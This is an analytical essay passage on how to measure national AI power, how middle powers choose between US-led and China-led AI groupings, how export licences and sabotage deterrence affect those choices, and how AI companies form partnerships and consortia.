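Analysts can measure a country's AI power by what goes into AI, what comes out of it or how widely people use it. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives each country's share of the world's GPU cluster performance, the combined speed of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports investment, counts of notable models and the spread of industrial robots. The other figures are rounded estimates from Microsoft, the energy think tank Ember and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models.

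| Measure | United States | China | US ÷ China | Middle powers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 | About 10% for all other countries | Segal |
| Input: private AI investment, 2025 | $286bn | $12.4bn | 23 | – | Brookings |
| Input: planned infrastructure spending, 2026 | Over $700bn (five companies) | – | – | EU: about $35bn in total | Brookings |
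| Input: electricity generated, 2024 | 4,400 TWh | 10,000 TWh | 0.4 | Japan 1,000, South Korea 600 | Ember |
| Output: notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 1.7 | South Korea 8 | Brookings |
| Output: average lag behind the best models, 2023–25 | None | 7 months | – | – | Epoch AI |
| Use: working-age people using AI, late 2025 | 28% | 16% | 1.8 | South Korea 30% | Microsoft |
| Use: industrial robots installed, 2024 | Part of the other 46% | 54% | Below 0.9 | Part of the other 46% | Brookings |

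The United States leads China by 23 to 1 in private investment but by less than 2 to 1 in notable models, and China leads in electricity and robots. Part of the investment gap exists only because the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. The American and European infrastructure figures also measure different things. The American figure is a year's capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, not all of it for AI, while the European figure combines public and private money for a programme of large AI data centres.

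The American lead over China in private investment roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from a ratio of about 12 to 1, while the lead in notable models shrank. Segal counts 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Chinese developers may be getting more from each dollar, or the count may be a poor guide, since it gives a modest model the same weight as the world's best. South Korea's eight models put it third among the countries that Brookings lists, but they do not match the best American or Chinese systems.

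An index modelled on CINC could average the American and Chinese shares of compute, private investment, electricity and notable models. The United States would then have 68% of the two countries' combined total. If the index left out compute and investment, the American share would be 47%, and China would lead. Which measures to include depends on what will limit AI in the next few years. American companies have the chips, but they need electricity to run them, and China can build power stations quickly.

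AI adoption raises the old question of how much a state's size matters. A larger share of Americans than of Chinese use AI, but China has more than four times as many working-age people. These figures imply roughly 60 million American users and 160 million Chinese ones. Microsoft can also measure AI use less well in China than in most countries, because Chinese users mostly rely on other companies' services.

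Shares are most misleading for chips. South Korea leads in the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, Europe supplies the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment. These contributions are small beside $700 billion of spending, but American companies could not easily replace them. The Shapley–Shubik index similarly measures a player's power by how often others need that player in order to win, rather than by the player's weight.

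There is no comparable figure for the military use of AI. Segal reports that American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to support operations in Iran, and that China has a comprehensive policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces. An analyst cannot tell from these facts how much either country's forces have gained.

### Why the figures are hard to interpret

CINC is based on the assumption that a government can use its country's steel and soldiers, but American AI capability belongs mostly to private companies. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment had exceeded $109 billion the year before. During a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while US forces were using its model. Segal contrasts the United States with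 China, where the Communist Party is clearly in command, although companies' interests do not always match the state's. If Washington could count on only 60% of the compute that American companies own and Beijing on all of China's, the American lead would fall from 5:1 to 3:1.

The companies also know more than anyone else about what their models can do. They may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so rankings of public models can understate the leader's strength. A government whose intelligence agency has a source inside a company might see a much larger gap between the leader and its rivals than other governments do. A company may also exaggerate what its models can do.

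Public tests lose their value as models improve, because once two models both score close to 100%, the test can no longer show which is better at harder work. Suppose one model scores 98% and another 95%. If each score is the chance of completing one step of a longer task, and the steps are independent, the first model completes 20 steps without error 67% of the time and the second only 36%.

A country can also use AI that it does not control. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Measures of adoption taken a week earlier would have included foreign users' access in their countries' strength. Owning the hardware gives only partial protection. Noetra, a Japanese project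 to develop AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, but Brookings points out that these would remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from users who have already downloaded it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its average lag for Chinese models was seven months, even though many of the leading open-weight models were Chinese. The two averages cover different sets of models, and a lag in months depends heavily on which models and dates an analyst includes.

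A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability. If AI capability, on some useful scale, doubles every year, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as a country seven months behind. If it doubles every four months, the leader is more than three times as capable. Imitation could therefore keep the lag constant while the gap in capability widened. Segal warns that the gap could grow further if advanced models can speed up AI development, in which case middle powers would never catch up.

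### How a wrong estimate reverses a forecast

Suppose a middle power will balance against the leader if it and the leader's rival would together be stronger, and will otherwise join the leader for safety. Analysts who look only at public models give the leader 50 points, the rival 30 and the middle power 25.

| Estimate | Leader | Rival and middle power | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models only | 50 | 30 + 25 = 55 | Balancing |
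| Leader's unreleased model included | 60 | 30 + 25 = 55 | Bandwagoning |
| Rival copies part of the advance | 60 | 38 + 25 = 63 | Balancing |

The leader was ahead of the rival in every row, so the analysts ranked the two correctly, but they still got the forecast wrong. To get it right, they needed to know the gap to within five points. Carroll and Kenkel's results suggest that political scientists cannot measure even conventional power that precisely.

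The published figures differ by far more. The United States has about 75% of the world's compute, so by that measure no coalition of other countries could outweigh it. A theory in which states balance only when they have a chance of success would then predict bandwagoning or staying out. By electricity, China by itself is ahead of the United States, so a middle power that wanted to join the weaker side would choose the United States. By notable models, the United States has 59 and China and South Korea together have 43, a gap that other countries might make up.

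Adding up countries' shares of compute can overstate a coalition's AI capability. Ten countries with 1% of the world's compute each do not have a tenth of its AI capability unless they agree where to put the chips, who may use them and whose model to train. Brookings reports that European governments still compete over these questions. AI partners could therefore get in each other's way, as the allied armies did.

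A middle power acts on its own estimate of a leading state's strength rather than the analysts' estimate. If its government believes the public rankings, it may balance against a state that is too strong to stop. It may also submit to a state it could have resisted, if it believes a company's exaggerated claims. Both choices would puzzle an analyst who later learns the true figures.

### Present strength and expected strength

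Governments often respond to the strength they expect a rival to have. In 1914 some German leaders favoured an early war because they thought Russia would be too strong once it finished rearming in about 1917. William Wohlforth showed in *The Perception of Power* (1987) that such judgments could be badly wrong. European leaders dismissed Russia as weak after Japan defeated it in 1905 and greatly overrated it by 1914, although its population and industry had changed far less than their estimates of its power.

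Governments may disagree more about how AI will develop than about present measurements of power, so two that accept every number in the table could still respond differently to the leading state. Many leaders of AI companies expect superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, within three to five years if larger models keep bringing predictable gains. Other researchers doubt it. A government that believes the companies has reason to act against the leading state, or secure its favour, before the gap becomes permanent, while one that expects progress to slow can wait for imitators to make the technology cheap.

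The speed of the shift determines how long a coalition has to form. Let *C* be the coalition's present strength, *L* the leader's, and *d* the time in which the leader's strength doubles relative to the coalition's. The leader catches up after

$$t=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)$$

Suppose the coalition is now 1.5 times as strong as the leader, and *d* is the time the leader's strength takes to double relative to the coalition's. If *d* is two years, the leader catches up in about 14 months. If *d* is six months, it catches up in about three and a half months. France and Russia took from August 1891 to January 1894 to conclude their alliance, and the talks that produced NATO lasted about a year. Coalitions that have to build something take even longer. The EU announced its plan for large AI data centres in February 2025 but didn't invite bids to build them until 30 July 2026.

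If AI shifts power quickly, the best time to balance against the leader is early, when it looks least dangerous and each state is most tempted to leave the effort to others. By the time the danger is obvious, the coalition may be too weak to counter it. The leader could promise not to exploit its future advantage, but James Fearon argued in 1995 that a rising state cannot easily make such a promise believable, so its rivals may prefer to fight while they still can. Sabotage or an attack on a data centre does not require a treaty, so a rival with only months to respond may act alone.

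## States choosing sides over AI chips and models

Governments have to choose AI suppliers before anyone can reliably rank the AI powers, because their companies, hospitals and armed forces are already buying chips and models. By late 2026 they could join a group led by the United States, an organisation led by China or, at some risk, both. Some were also trying to pool money and build their own systems. All of these arrangements are looser than alliances, because their members do not promise to defend each other.

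### The groupings on offer

| Arrangement | Members | What members undertake | What they hope to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories (September 2026) | To cooperate on supply chains and on protecting technology | American chips, models and investment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories (August 2026) | To pay annual dues and work towards common standards | Chinese open-weight models, training, a vote |
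| EU gigafactory programme | EU states | Up to €10bn of public money | Up to seven large AI data centres |
| US–China dialogue | United States, China | To exchange views and report serious incidents | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings |

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Varghese reported in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* that the UAE became the ninth signatory in January. The first eight were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea. India joined in February and the EU in June. According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the framework pushes them towards joint projects and coordinated export controls.

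On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They called the protection of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. Five are proposed, on subjects including supply chains and security. The text does not oblige the United States to supply chips, or anyone else to supply minerals or machines.

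The ten were the nine signatories of January plus India. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that a looser group of 35 had signed a statement on AI opportunity in June. The groups shrink from 35 to 24 to ten as cooperation becomes closer. This pattern resembles what the size principle predicts, though the ten may just be the earliest members.

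The United States also has an export programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government can help finance the ones it selects. A foreign buyer gets a working system quickly but may find it hard to replace any one part with a rival's product.

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and four others signed on 31 July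 (Fudan University, 2026), and the total had reached 38 by 12 August.

The Russian analyst Anna Sytnik describes the organisation's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"). Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It can accept voluntary contributions as well as dues, and the agreement does not limit how much one donor may give. China could therefore pay for most of the work and so shape it, even though it has only one of the 38 votes.

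The United States and China are also talking to each other. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet from September 2026 announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel.

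Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rivals can make such agreements without becoming partners, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline in 1963.

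### How five states have chosen

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches for states that cannot lead in AI: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Most governments combine these.

The UAE comes closest to bandwagoning for profit. One of its ministers said that joining Pax Silica gave it technology many countries lack, faster American approval of its investments and a seat at the table, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). It is also building one of the world's largest data-centre sites with American technology. Iran is a dangerous neighbour, so by Walt's definition the UAE may also be balancing, but profit explains this choice better because the benefits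 the minister listed were all commercial.

India is harder to classify. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) groups it with South Korea and Singapore as "technological swing states", which delay commitments, align selectively and mediate between rival sets of rules. This is hedging, but India also seems to be balancing against China. It fought Chinese troops on their shared border in 2020, has banned many Chinese apps and stayed out of WAICO, which Brazil and Russia, its partners in BRICS, had joined. It seems to be hedging against dependence on the United States, partly by subsidising computing capacity at home. India may also have expected more from Pax Silica than it offers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that Indian media presented the group as a semiconductor club, while the State Department always said it was more about AI.

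Japan is specialising within an existing alliance. It supplies chip materials and production equipment, and it backs Noetra, a robotics project in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. Noetra could be a hedge against American model developers, but Nvidia will supply its chips. Japan's alignment with the United States over AI fits its wider policy of balancing against China.

France wants more independence but has had trouble getting it. Brookings reports that it at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. France's leading AI company, Mistral, gives European customers an alternative to American models, but relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. France's policy is better described as hedging than as balancing against the United States. It probably doesn't count as balancing by Brooks and Wohlforth's test, because France has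 sought technological independence since the 1960s, when the United States was hardly its only worry.

Kazakhstan is the clearest hedger, having joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. Under the draft, signatories of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Sytnik notes that WAICO's agreement allows members to belong to both, so the pressure to choose comes from Washington. Singapore, one of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, was also considering an invitation to join WAICO.

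### Would pooling resources work?

The case against pooling starts with how far behind the EU is. Five American companies expect to spend about 20 times as much in 2026 alone as the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories over several years, and the first gigafactory will probably not open until about mid-2028. Leicht wrote in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025) that middle powers control neither the compute nor the advanced models they need, so their access depends on American and Chinese policy. A middle power must find a patron and prove that it can prevent leaks if the great powers treat AI as a weapon, but it only needs something to sell in return if they sell AI like oil.

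A rough calculation shows that pooling would do little to help other countries catch up, though Leicht does not call it futile. The United States has about 7.5 times as much AI computing capacity as all other countries except China combined. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If those countries pooled all their capacity and used it as efficiently as the Americans, they could match today's largest American training runs in 15 to 17 months. By then the leading models would have improved, as would the open-weight models that trail them by a few months, so the coalition would have spent a large sum on a model worse than those it could download.

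Brookings largely accepts this. It argues that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the case for building another general-purpose model. Middle powers should instead, in its view, focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the supplier. It estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions.

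It proposes using public purchasing to address the shortage of money. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so spending 1% of that on AI from coalition members would bring suppliers €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. But governments would have to divert this from other purchases, and trade rules limit how far they can favour particular countries' suppliers.

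In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that small coalitions could bargain with a superpower without matching its spending if their members combined strengths that are hard to replace. As examples, she cites the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML and a figure showing that Germany and South Korea purify 69% of China's silicon.

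However, countries can lose such leverage by using it. Liu notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Brookings advises against using these positions to pressure other countries, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. But a supplier that could never withhold anything would have no leverage. Middle powers probably gain most by making it clear that they could cut off supplies, without actually doing so.

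Brookings suggests starting with a few governments and companies around Noetra and admitting others later. It bases this on a contrast between Airbus, which had one company responsible for delivery and customers with binding orders, and Gaia-X, a European cloud project with diffuse governance, little capital and no product for which any one party was responsible. Brookings also proposes giving members access in proportion to their contributions and deciding major allocations by supermajority, so that no single member could block them. Each new member may add money and customers, but it also adds another government that wants the data centre on its own territory, which is a different reason for starting small from Riker's.

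### Licences and the fear of being cut off

A customer of the United States can lose access to chips or models even if Washington breaks no promise. When Washington's order led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, allied users lost them along with everyone else. This is abandonment in Glenn Snyder's sense only if customers had reason to count on continued access. When the United States imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chips for China in 2025, this was not abandonment, because China was a rival and had no reason to count on access.

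The American rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a better test. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the stated ground that chips might end up in China. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. Indonesia and Brazil had joined China's organisation, but Singapore belonged to the American one. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced the rule on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule also restored licence requirements for a wider set of countries, including the UAE and Qatar, two more of the declaration's ten signatories.

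Countries can also lose control over how they use chips they already have. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American authorisation to provide computing above a set threshold to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a modern data centre. An owner may therefore have to turn away Chinese customers long after paying for the hardware.

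These rules create a problem like the one Snyder described. A government that stays close to Washington may reduce its risk of losing access, but it faces pressure to copy American export controls and may suffer Chinese retaliation, such as restrictions on rare earths. A government that keeps its distance avoids some of that pressure but becomes easier to cut off. Vague declarations favour the supplier, which can still change its licences while its partners decide how much to invest in American systems.

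Fear of being cut off can also lead a customer state to build its own industry. In the 1960s the United States refused to license powerful computers for France's nuclear weapons programme. France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a national computer industry, but the plan never produced a lasting rival to IBM. A middle power that responded to licence rules in the same way today would start further behind the leading producers than France did.

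### Sabotage as a substitute for alliance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another way to restrain a leader. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state with a decisive lead in AI could threaten its rivals' survival, so they would try to stop it from gaining one. They would spy on its project, covertly sabotage its training runs, attack the power supply of its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none should gain by racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

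A state that can sabotage an AI project does not need allies strong enough to outweigh the leading state. This ability would help if AI shifts power faster than a coalition can form, but it also gives other states a reason to pass the buck. If China stopped an American bid for dominance, France and India would benefit without taking any risk.

Whether a threat of sabotage is believable depends on what the attacker knows and what it fears. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance if left alone, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, *D* the loss from being dominated and *E* the expected cost of retaliation. An attack is worthwhile when

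$$p\,s\,D > E$$

With *s* = 0.5, *D* = 100 and *E* = 20, *p* must exceed 40%.

Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that MAIM has an observability problem, because governments may be unable to tell how close a rival is. Suppose one in ten large projects is dangerous, and intelligence agencies raise alarms about 90% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones. For every 100 projects, they would raise nine true alarms and 18 false ones. Only a third of the alarms would be correct, so the state should not attack even after an alarm. If the agencies halved their false alarms, attacking would be worthwhile, but half of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

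Critics also object that the threshold is unclear. AI improves in many small steps, and a government that waits for obvious proof of dominance may act too late to prevent it. Hendrycks and his co-authors pay particular attention to AI systems that do AI research with little human help, since these could speed up progress sharply. Outsiders would still struggle to tell such a project from one in which people use AI heavily.

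The third difficulty is escalation. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, warned in 2025 that attacks on data centres could start a wider war. In the example, if the expected loss from retaliation exceeds 50, an attack would not be justified even if the attacker were certain about the rival's project, so the threat would deter nobody. The leader can also make sabotage less effective by spreading its work across many sites. An attack that only delays a project may have to be repeated.

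Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information or exact red lines. Nuclear powers, for example, have often left their thresholds vague. The original paper proposes building data centres away from cities, agreeing on inspections and making clear in advance how each side would respond, to reduce the danger of escalation. It also argues that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whatever policy anyone adopts, so it is better to make the response predictable.

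That last argument is the strongest, but it supports preparing for sabotage more than relying on it. Mutual assured destruction depended on weapons that each side could count and an attack that could not be mistaken for research. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could provide some of the clarity that AI lacks, but they would first have to decide what each side must report.

### A trading leader that rations what it sells

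Levy and Thompson's findings on land and sea powers suggest two ways states might react to a leader in AI. If governments saw the United States as European states once saw Napoleon's France, its neighbours and strongest rivals should be uniting against it. Most should be buying from it if they see it as a trading power. So far their behaviour fits the second pattern much better. Most of the richest economies belong to Pax Silica, directly or through the EU, and no group of middle powers has formed to weaken the American lead.

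WAICO is weak evidence of balancing. Russia and Iran have clear reasons to oppose the United States, and Iran's representatives condemned American military uses of AI at the organisation's first summit, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. But Indonesia, Brazil and most African members have more obvious reasons to want cheap models and training than to oppose the United States. The organisation has no military role, and in November China's ambassador invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

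China's neighbours do not behave as the theory of land powers would predict either. At least seven of the 14 countries that share a land border with China have signed the WAICO agreement, including Vietnam, which has long disputed islands with China. Of the 14, only India and Kazakhstan are known to have joined Pax Silica. Joining a standards body does not protect a state from China or place it under Chinese control, so the WAICO signatories could join without deciding what they would do in a military crisis.

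Britain, an earlier trading leader, usually gained by selling more cloth to anyone who could pay, whereas American officials fear that each exported chip might help China. They therefore invite many states to sign declarations but ration the chips. Under the earlier condition for opposing a supplier, a partner that receives less from the leader also loses less by resisting it. So far, export licences have led customers to look for alternatives. It would be a much stronger sign of balancing if the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea withheld machines, materials or memory from American companies, but none had done so by November 2026.

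## Partnerships, consortia and open-weight coalitions among AI companies

AI companies choose partners much as states do, but they can also license each other's work, train a model together or buy a partner. In 1993 Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett proposed a landscape theory of alignment, which researchers have since tested on both states and companies. It uses the players' sizes and how well each pair gets along to predict which players will end up in the same camp. The theory has no threshold for winning and does not assume that anyone fears the strongest player.

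### Sorting players into two camps

Axelrod and Bennett gave each player *i* a level of frustration in any arrangement *X*:

$$F_i(X)=\sum_{j\neq i} s_j\,p_{ij}\,d_{ij}(X)$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the size of player *j*, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the propensity of *i* and *j* to work together, which is positive for friends and negative for rivals. The distance *d<sub>ij</sub>* is 0 if they are in the same camp and 1 otherwise. A player's frustration therefore rises when it is separated from a large friend and falls when it is separated from a large rival. An arrangement is stable if no player can reduce its frustration by changing camps.

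Suppose two rival model developers, P and Q, have sizes 5 and 4, and a chip supplier, R, has size 3. P and Q have a propensity of −1 to work with each other, and each has a propensity of +1 to work with R.

| Camps | P's frustration | Q's frustration | R's frustration | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R against Q | −4 | −2 | 4 | Yes |
| Q and R against P | −1 | −5 | 5 | No, R would switch |
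| P and Q against R | 3 | 3 | 9 | No, any of them would switch |
| All three together | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, P or Q would leave |

R likes both developers equally, so it joins the larger one. If any two of the three could win together, the size principle and balance-of-power theory would both predict a coalition of Q and R instead. In landscape theory, R would join Q only if its propensity to work with Q were more than a quarter higher than its propensity to work with P.

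Axelrod and Bennett applied the theory to 17 European countries, using 1936 data. They measured each country's size with the Correlates of War index and estimated propensities from factors such as border disputes, religion, type of government and past wars. Of the 65,536 ways to divide 17 countries into two camps, only two were stable. The one with less total frustration matched the sides in the Second World War for every country except Poland and Portugal, which it put in Germany's camp. A random division would come that close only about 0.2% of the time.

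In 1995 Axelrod, Bennett and three colleagues tested a version of the theory on nine computer companies that had chosen in 1988 between two groups promoting rival standards for the Unix operating system. The researchers assumed that a company wants to join a large group but avoid its closest competitors. They again found two stable arrangements, one of which correctly placed every company except IBM. This is weaker evidence than the European result, because nine companies can split into two groups in only 256 ways and the theory produced two predictions. At least one of two random guesses would be this accurate about 8% of the time.

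In both tests the researchers already knew the outcome when they decided which quarrels and rivalries to count. Galam (1998), in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"*, also argued that the model does not yield most of the results its creators claimed. *Response to Galam's Comment* defended the model by pointing to how well its predictions matched real alignments. That does not settle the mathematical objection, since a model can fit two cases without supporting more general claims.

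AI companies also don't fit the assumption that everyone belongs to one of two camps, because many of them supply, fund and compete with one another at the same time.

| Coalition | Strongest company in the field | What members did | Larger than it needed to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 | Google | Opposed it | No |
| Anthropic and its investors, 2023 | OpenAI, with Microsoft | Opposed it | Yes, which reduced Anthropic's dependence |
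| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | OpenAI | Joined with it | No, it needed every leading developer |
| UALink, 2024 | Nvidia | Opposed it | Unclear |
| AI Alliance, 2023 | OpenAI | Opposed it loosely | Yes |
| Nemotron coalition, 2026 | Nvidia in chips | Joined it | Yes, Nvidia could train models alone |

None of these coalitions had a threshold like a parliamentary majority, so the last column is a judgement about what each was trying to do.

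### Exclusive partners

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began as a coalition of two and gradually lost its exclusive terms.

| Date | Main terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1bn and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model |
| January 2025 | Microsoft keeps only a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity |
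| October 2025 | That right ends. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, which commits to buying $250bn of its cloud services |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud |

The original deal between Microsoft and OpenAI looks like balancing against Google. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that the company was years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning and that he was worried about the gap with Google. OpenAI's founders had worried about Google's lead since 2015. But each partner also had a commercial reason for the deal. OpenAI needed computing capacity, and Microsoft wanted a product that other cloud companies could not sell.

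That product was worth more to Microsoft while nobody else had it, so a third partner would have reduced its value. The partnership opened to other suppliers when OpenAI wanted more computing capacity than Microsoft was willing to build. Suppose OpenAI could earn 60 with Microsoft's capacity alone and 100 with all the capacity it wanted. If another supplier charged 20 for the rest, OpenAI and Microsoft would have 80 to divide instead of 60, and both could gain by ending the exclusive arrangement. Microsoft still had to be paid for giving up its rights, and the $250 billion commitment looks like that side payment.

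Anthropic avoided relying on a single backer from the start. Google invested in it in early 2023, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September and another $4 billion in November 2024. Amazon and Google compete in cloud computing, but both wanted a strong alternative to OpenAI and Microsoft. Either could have funded Anthropic alone, but having both let Anthropic train on two companies' chips and meant that neither could cut it off completely.

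The two sides then invested in each other's partners. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. These companies were hedging, which landscape theory does not easily accommodate. An analyst could assign partly aligned companies a distance between 0 and 1, but would have to choose the number.

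Competition authorities have limited powers over such deals when nobody acquires control. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned that the deals could make it costly to switch suppliers and give investors sensitive information about their rivals.

### Consortia with and without the leader

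Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, which excludes most AI companies, but the forum has no reason to leave out a company that qualifies, because a safety practice is no less useful to one member when another adopts it. Neither the size principle nor balance-of-power theory explains much about whom the forum admitted, since members do not divide a prize and the leader of the field was among the founders.

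Chinese companies later gave them something closer to an external rival. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The three companies were balancing on this one issue while they kept competing on everything else.

The UALink group is a clearer case of balancing. Nvidia's NVLink connects many AI chips so they can work almost as one, but it is best suited to customers who buy everything from Nvidia. In May 2024, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced an open alternative. Amazon joined before the group incorporated that October, and Apple and Alibaba joined its board in January 2025. The group's first specification, from April 2025, can link up to 1,024 chips.

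Nvidia responded by offering some of what the group wanted. In May 2025 it began letting other companies connect their own chips through NVLink, and two UALink members, Astera Labs and Synopsys, were among its first partners. That September it announced a $5 billion investment in Intel, which agreed to build processors that use NVLink. In December Amazon said that its next Trainium chip would support NVLink too. Nvidia could lead without these companies, but it could gain by weakening the coalition against it. Political scientists such as Timothy Crawford call the use of concessions to divide opponents a wedge strategy. None of the companies had to leave UALink to accept, so its members now oppose Nvidia less strongly than their membership suggests.

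### When another member helps

*Standards Coalitions Formation and Market Structure in Network Industries* (Economides and Skrzypacz, 2003) models companies that first choose a standard and then compete to sell products. A company that joins a group gains from the other products compatible with its own, but also faces more competition from them.

Suppose exclusive access to a model is worth 12, which the partners share equally. In a standards group, by contrast, suppose each other member adds 2 to a company's gains by making its products more useful, while competition reduces those gains by 0.1 times the square of the number of other members.

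| Members | Gain to each from exclusive access | Gain to each from a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 7.5 |

With exclusive access, value per member falls as soon as the group starts to grow, and McKelvey and Smith proved that coalitions stay minimal under this condition. Value per member rises with the standard until the group has 11 members, so companies in a smaller group should recruit even if they already have enough members to make the standard work.

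Companies may still form several groups rather than join one. *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (Van Wegberg, 2003) notes that the information technology industry has many standards groups, some of which compete, and that this may prevent agreement on a common standard. A company may prefer a smaller group in which its own technology is central. Broadcom was one of UALink's first eight backers but was not on the board when UALink incorporated. It later promoted a rival design based on Ethernet, the networking standard in which it is strong.

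### Who pays for an open-weight model

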